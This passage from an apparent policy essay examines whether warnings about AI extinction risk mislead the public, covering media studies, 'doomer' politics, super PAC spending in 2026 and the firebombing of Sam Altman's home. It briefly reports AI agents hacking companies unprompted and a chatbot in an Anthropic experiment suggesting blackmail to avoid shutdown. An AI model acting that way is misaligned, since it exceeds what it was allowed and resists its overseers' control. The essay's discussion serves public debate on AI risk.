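Müller and Spielkamp object to using surveys like this as evidence at all. They call a probability of extinction "false precision" because it is one person's judgement about something that has never happened, unlike a probability for a coin, which comes from many tosses. The objection is sound, but it weakens the charge of distortion, because someone who thinks no figure deserves trust cannot show that a campaigner's figure is too high.

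It is easier to show that a campaigner sounds too certain. The extinction statement gave no probability, so it is consistent with almost any of the researchers' answers. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses no doubt, and even researchers near the top of the middle 90 per cent, who put the risk at 70 per cent, would not agree with it. A reader who thinks researchers generally share that confidence is misinformed about the field, even if the book turns out to be right.

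A warning that went beyond the evidence in 2023 may no longer do so. That year, Gebru and colleagues dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked other companies without being told to, and an OpenAI model has outperformed most expert virologists on a test. These developments do not prove that extinction is likely.

### The "technopanic" argument

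Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make the fullest case that the warnings mislead people. They work at or with think tanks that favour light regulation, and one of these, the Abundance Institute, published their work. They define a technopanic as an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, stoked by people who exaggerate the threat. They say that algorithms can do real harm and that many critics argue reasonably. They are concerned about writing with features such as talk of godlike powers and the end times, allusions to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their downsides.

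They blame the economics of news for much of this. Ian Hogarth's article on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. An editor at The Guardian found that a piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. In June 2023 TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Newsrooms with falling advertising revenue have little reason to avoid such headlines, and once one outlet has run one, the next needs a stronger one.

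Films have made the story of dangerous AI familiar, so it is easier to tell. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, a humanities scholar says that vivid thought experiments make the danger from advanced AI "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Its familiarity from films doesn't make it less likely, either.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that frightened politicians will pass laws that stifle useful technology, and they want less regulation, while Gebru and colleagues want more. Both groups agree that extinction gets too much attention, but they want officials to use the attention this would free up in nearly opposite ways.

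Their examples of what politicians did only partly support their argument. Britain did put Hogarth in charge of its AI taskforce. But Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month in 2023 over privacy, and the US senators they criticise were worried about children, fraud and harassment. So some of the strictest measures in their account came from concern about ordinary harms. They also cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end by the close of the century unless a world government controlled all major weapons. They credit the world's survival to voluntary cooperation, but leave out binding arms-control treaties with inspections. Governments signed some of those treaties partly because people were afraid.

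### What newspapers printed

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that existential risk "gets most of the attention" in media coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) later examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. The articles all reported a negative effect of AI and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers counted them by category, and an article could fall into several.

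| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one article in fourteen. Outlets on the political right mentioned it somewhat more often (9.1 per cent) than those on the left (6.8 per cent). Stories about jobs and elections took up far more space than stories about extinction, though the environment received the least coverage.

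These figures have some weaknesses. Paywalls and dead links blocked access to about three-quarters of the articles the researchers found, so prestigious newspapers that charge for access may be under-represented. A language model sorted the articles, and its labels often differed from those of human coders, although the researchers kept only the categories in which it found most of the relevant cases. The count also gives a TIME cover the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and an average over nearly three years hides the peak of May and June 2023. Still, these errors would have to be enormous to turn 7 per cent into most of the attention.

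The tone of news coverage also offers little support for the technopanic argument. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the implied lesson of articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI carried cautionary lessons much more often than those elsewhere, but North American news is more negative in general. Its AI articles were negative less often than its articles on other subjects, at about 33 per cent compared with 41 per cent. When Piper and Pearman allowed for this general negativity, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to five. Many of those lessons concerned greed or bias, so even the remaining gap does not measure panic about extinction.

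Closer studies of leading newspapers reached similar conclusions. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three American dailies wrote cautiously and covered AI's current effects more than speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a product were its developers or sellers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found more nuance than hype in three papers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges plenty of sensational stories about killer robots, but argues that it is a larger problem when reporters repeat the industry's claims about what its products can do. If that is right, coverage may mislead readers more through overly favorable accounts of AI than through frightening ones.

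Newspapers also differ in what they cover as AI safety. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. In stories about AI failures, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable systems with weak safeguards. A regular reader of right-leaning outlets could well get the picture that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe, even though it is not typical of the press as a whole.

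### Whether a frightening warning is a false one

A frightening warning misleads people only if it overstates the danger. A headline about extinction would be absurd if the risk were one in a billion, but restrained if it were one in five. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mostly assume that the warnings overstate the danger, which is the point in dispute.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), written partly in answer to *Nature*'s editorial, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An engineer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that a lift will stop between floors may reasonably delay the repair, but the same chance that the cable will snap is a reason to close the lift. The essay also suggests that people should care about both the near and the distant risks of AI, and about the connections between them. This is a good defence of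 discussing extinction at a probability of 5 per cent, but not of describing that probability as a near certainty.

Researchers could test whether warnings mislead people by asking readers about facts that can be checked, which doesn't require agreement on the size of the danger. They could ask people who have read a warning whether AI researchers disagree widely, and whether today's chatbots are conscious, as Gebru and colleagues feared people would think. Someone who finishes an article believing that most researchers expect extinction has been misled, whatever the true risk is. So far, experiments on these warnings have mostly asked people for their own estimate of the danger, and nobody can say whether those estimates are right.

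## The political backlash against AI warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who helped write the "technopanic" argument, has spent years mapping the groups that warn about existential risk and their donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used this work to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI. Three months earlier, investors and an OpenAI founder had launched a political fund of about $100 million to keep regulation light. Some people who worry about AI now wonder whether the opposition provoked by the warnings outweighs their benefits.

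### "Doomer" as a political label

In August 2025, Sacks publicly opposed "doomers", a loose term for people who expect AI to end in disaster, and argued that humans were still in control of AI, according to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). By January 2026 he was equating calls for more safety measures with giving up the race for AI dominance, Fortune (2026) reported.

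The industry's political committees adopted the word too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that they apply it to the whole AI safety community, which they accuse of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

The label "doomer" helps a bill's opponents because it shifts the argument from the bill to its supporters' beliefs. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A legislator could vote for that after reading about one hacked company, without having any opinion on extinction. If an opponent calls her a doomer, she first has to explain that she doesn't expect the world to end.

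### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks alleged that a network of billionaires in the effective altruism movement had spent $1 billion on what he called propaganda. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the research Sacks relied on, in which Weiss-Blatt documented hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors. These included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down, with no grassroots.

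Much of the critics' case is well documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the main funders of the warnings, were also early investors in Anthropic, so they had a stake in a company that presents itself as the careful AI developer.

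But the $1 billion is a poor measure of propaganda because it covers efforts to study or reduce the risk. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, also paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim. He added that rich people's concern about a risk is no argument against taking it seriously.

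As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the gap can't be attributed to a few donors. Adelstein's better objection is that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while these donors worry about extinction. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, extinction should be among the public's main fears, but it has ranked near the bottom in surveys.

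### Paid influencers

Safety groups do pay for online videos. ControlAI, the group that briefed British lawmakers, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the popular science channel SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme that plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of their output in that time to deal with AI's effects on society.

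At $100,000 a month, the institute's programme would cost $1.2 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the billion that Sacks described. The fellowship also covered automation at work, so some of the money may have added to ordinary worries about jobs. That weakens Adelstein's objection a little. Payment also did not always secure agreement. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

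ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defended the practice, saying such creators are a big source of information for the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over its safety practices, made almost the opposite complaint to Sacks's, saying that many people in the safety movement were "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

### The money on both sides

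Both sides fought the 2026 American elections mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. With its affiliates, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

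Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence an election. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for public education leaves the group more of its other donors' money for campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the network $1 million.

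Each side's spending helped the other raise money. Public First Action had raised over $80 million by the end of June, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited the surge to anger at attacks on candidates who favoured regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Watchdogs do not necessarily see the two networks as opposites. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors who gave more than $180 million to groups tied to the industry, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters whichever policy they promote.

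### How the candidates fared

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a New York seat in the House of Representatives. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Voters had no chance to reject AI safety in this election, because Lasher had campaigned on it as well. The industry won even though the side that wanted regulation outspent it by nearly two to one. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that the groups' spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which Leading the Future did not want.

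The table shows seven general election races in which one or both networks had spent money. The figures come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), with an allied group | – | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
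| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Sam Forstag (Democrat), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | – | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
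| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts, over an independent |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First in two of its four. But Democrats won all six races they contested, in a year when their party took control of Congress. In Florida, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety side. The candidates' parties predicted these results better than the source of the advertising money did.

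These races are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation. Local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence, because they concerned AI alone. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters went against the data centres in 40 of 41. Andrews also thought it useful to call her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Leading the Future had done better in the spring, especially in Republican primaries. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported wins in Texas, North Carolina and Georgia. Some of these candidates were near-certain to win anyway. Super PACs like to give small sums to such candidates because it earns them goodwill and improves their record. As the general election approached, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone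 to contested races by late October. He quoted a campaign finance researcher who thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a federal complaint alleges that he meant to kill Altman and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Within three days somebody also fired a gun at the house, but the authorities attributed an anti-AI motive only to the firebombing.

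The evidence suggests that Moreno-Gama's motive was fear of human extinction. According to court documents described by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". A blog in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder (2026) reported that he had also apparently followed PauseAI, whose moderators once warned him about an ambiguous message.

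Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", and other Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman was more conciliatory. He linked the attack to a time of "great anxiety" about AI and called that anxiety justified, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

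PauseAI banned the suspect's account and said it pursued only nonviolent protest, such as petitions and public education. It also argued that people with real fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to act on those fears. Nobody has tested this claim, and nearly everyone who is frightened by warnings about AI and sees no remedy seems to avoid the subject, as Witte's model predicts.

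If the allegations are true, Lehane was probably right that talk of extinction motivated the attacker. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may think almost anything is permissible. This is a good reason for campaigners to condemn violence whenever they describe the danger, and to avoid presenting particular executives as murderers. It does little to justify silence, because the attack did not change how large the danger is, and Altman himself had signed a statement about extinction. The warnings continued after the attack, and by the end of July OpenAI had endorsed its own employees' letter on ways to slow AI down.

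### Whether talk of power encourages a race

Some people in the safety movement also worry that a government warned that AI could overpower every rival may decide to build it first. Campaigners usually say that advanced AI would be enormously powerful, which gives a government a reason to build it, and also that nobody could control it, which gives a reason not to.

A warning that convinces a government both that leading in AI is more valuable and that racing is more dangerous than it thought could make it race harder or hold back. Suppose the government values leading at 100 and thinks racing would raise its chance of leading from 20 to 60 per cent, an expected gain of 40. It also thinks racing adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster it values at −300, an expected loss of 30, so it races. If a campaigner convinces it that leading is worth 200, the expected gain doubles to 80 and it races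 harder. If the campaigner instead convinces it that racing adds a 20 per cent chance of disaster, the expected loss rises to 60 and it holds back.

The best evidence for the worry is the 2024 proposal to Congress for a Manhattan Project on AI. Anthropic wants regulation, but its announcements also combine warnings about AI with appeals to national competition. In February it warned of AI systems that act outside their users' control and, in the same text, asked for policies to keep America ahead in the AI race. In July it described a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, then called for tighter controls on chip exports. An official could reasonably conclude that the country needs more such models quickly.

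However, governments do not seem to need warnings to race. Trump's administration pursued dominance in AI while the president called fears of destruction a hoax, and the profits and military uses of AI are reason enough. Sacks, one of the most influential people in favour of racing, thought pessimism would slow America down and make it lose. The worry that warnings encourage racing seems justified for messages that dwell on what AI could do to an enemy, but much less so for messages about loss of control, which would leave the winner no better off than the loser.

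### Whether failed predictions spend credibility

Campaigners who predict a disaster that does not happen may find it harder to be heard the next time. Opponents also remember such predictions, as they remembered the 2023 pause letter, and use them against people who never made them.

Readers in Johanna Roniger's study found the frightening article less credible, but they were reacting immediately to its tone, so this is only slight evidence that people stop believing someone whose forecast failed. No experiment has followed the same people for years to see whether that happens.

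Online video gives creators a strong reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a real detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. But a viewer who looks up the experiment and finds that it was mostly about blackmail has a reason to distrust the next warning, even if it comes from someone else in the movement.

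Quiet years count more against a confident warning than a tentative one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent a year should expect three quiet years about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so three such years are weak evidence against them. Someone who puts it at 90 per cent should expect three quiet years only once in a thousand times. The extinction statement gave no probability or date, so quiet years cannot count against it, but it also cannot be checked. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027 is much easier to test because it gives a date.

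Campaigners reply that understatement can damage credibility too. If someone who privately expects extinction describes a milder danger to a lawmaker, the lawmaker may conclude that there is little to worry about, and may feel deceived on learning what that person really expects. ControlAI put "extinction" in its first sentence and still won 125 signatures. Events have also helped the alarmists, as the dial tests suggested once participants heard about the Hugging Face hack. The objection is sound about confident dates and misleading titles, but it isn't a reason to avoid discussing extinction.

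### Whether the cause becomes partisan

If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican legislators may oppose a safety bill out of loyalty, or for fear of a primary challenger, without considering the bill itself. A bill that only Democrats support would almost certainly fail, even though Democrats will control the new Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto what passes until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

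There are signs of a political split over AI regulation. California's and New York's AI laws came from Democratic legislators and governors. Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like california", 404 Media reported. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers either embraced AI safety or pushed back against it, and civil rights got too little attention.

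Yet voters are much less divided than Sacks and Anthropic are. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, and the conservatives in the dial tests supported every policy they were shown. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute noted that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders had all endorsed the same declaration on AI. Safety groups have also tried to prevent a partisan split. Public First runs a separate committee for each party, and its non-profit started a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

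The election made that harder, though for reasons that had little to do with AI. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, so Public First has fewer allies in the party than it spent money to elect. This argument worries me most of the three because campaigners can do only so much about it by changing their wording. They can avoid overconfident forecasts on their own, but they can't stop an opponent from calling a safety test woke.

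### The language or the threat of regulation

Leading the Future's choice of targets suggests that it cares more about laws than about language on AI risk. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such groups aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bores faced millions of dollars in attacks after co-writing a law that mentions deaths and damage but not extinction. Some of the group's donors and their colleagues have used stronger language than he did. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Brockman, who had given millions to Leading the Future, signed a memo in November 2026 that called for a shared limit on how intelligent AI may become.

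The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because nobody claims that Bitcoin will cause human extinction. According to White, the industry's super PACs spent more than $64 million in 2026 to defeat one Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Leading the Future copied their method of building a large fund and using it to frighten legislators. An industry that expects expensive rules will apparently pay to stop them, however mildly people argue for them.

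California's two bills also suggest that alarming language was not the main cause of opposition. SB 53 described loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 had, but it required far less of developers, and it became law. If the language had been the main cause, SB 53 should have met more opposition than SB 1047.

The language of the warnings did matter in other ways. Opponents drew the word "doomer" from it, and the man accused of attacking Altman's house probably drew his motive from it. Sacks's complaint was partly about public opinion, which frightening videos may well affect. But when he explained his quarrel with Anthropic, he said that "the real issue is not research" and went on to discuss state-level regulation.
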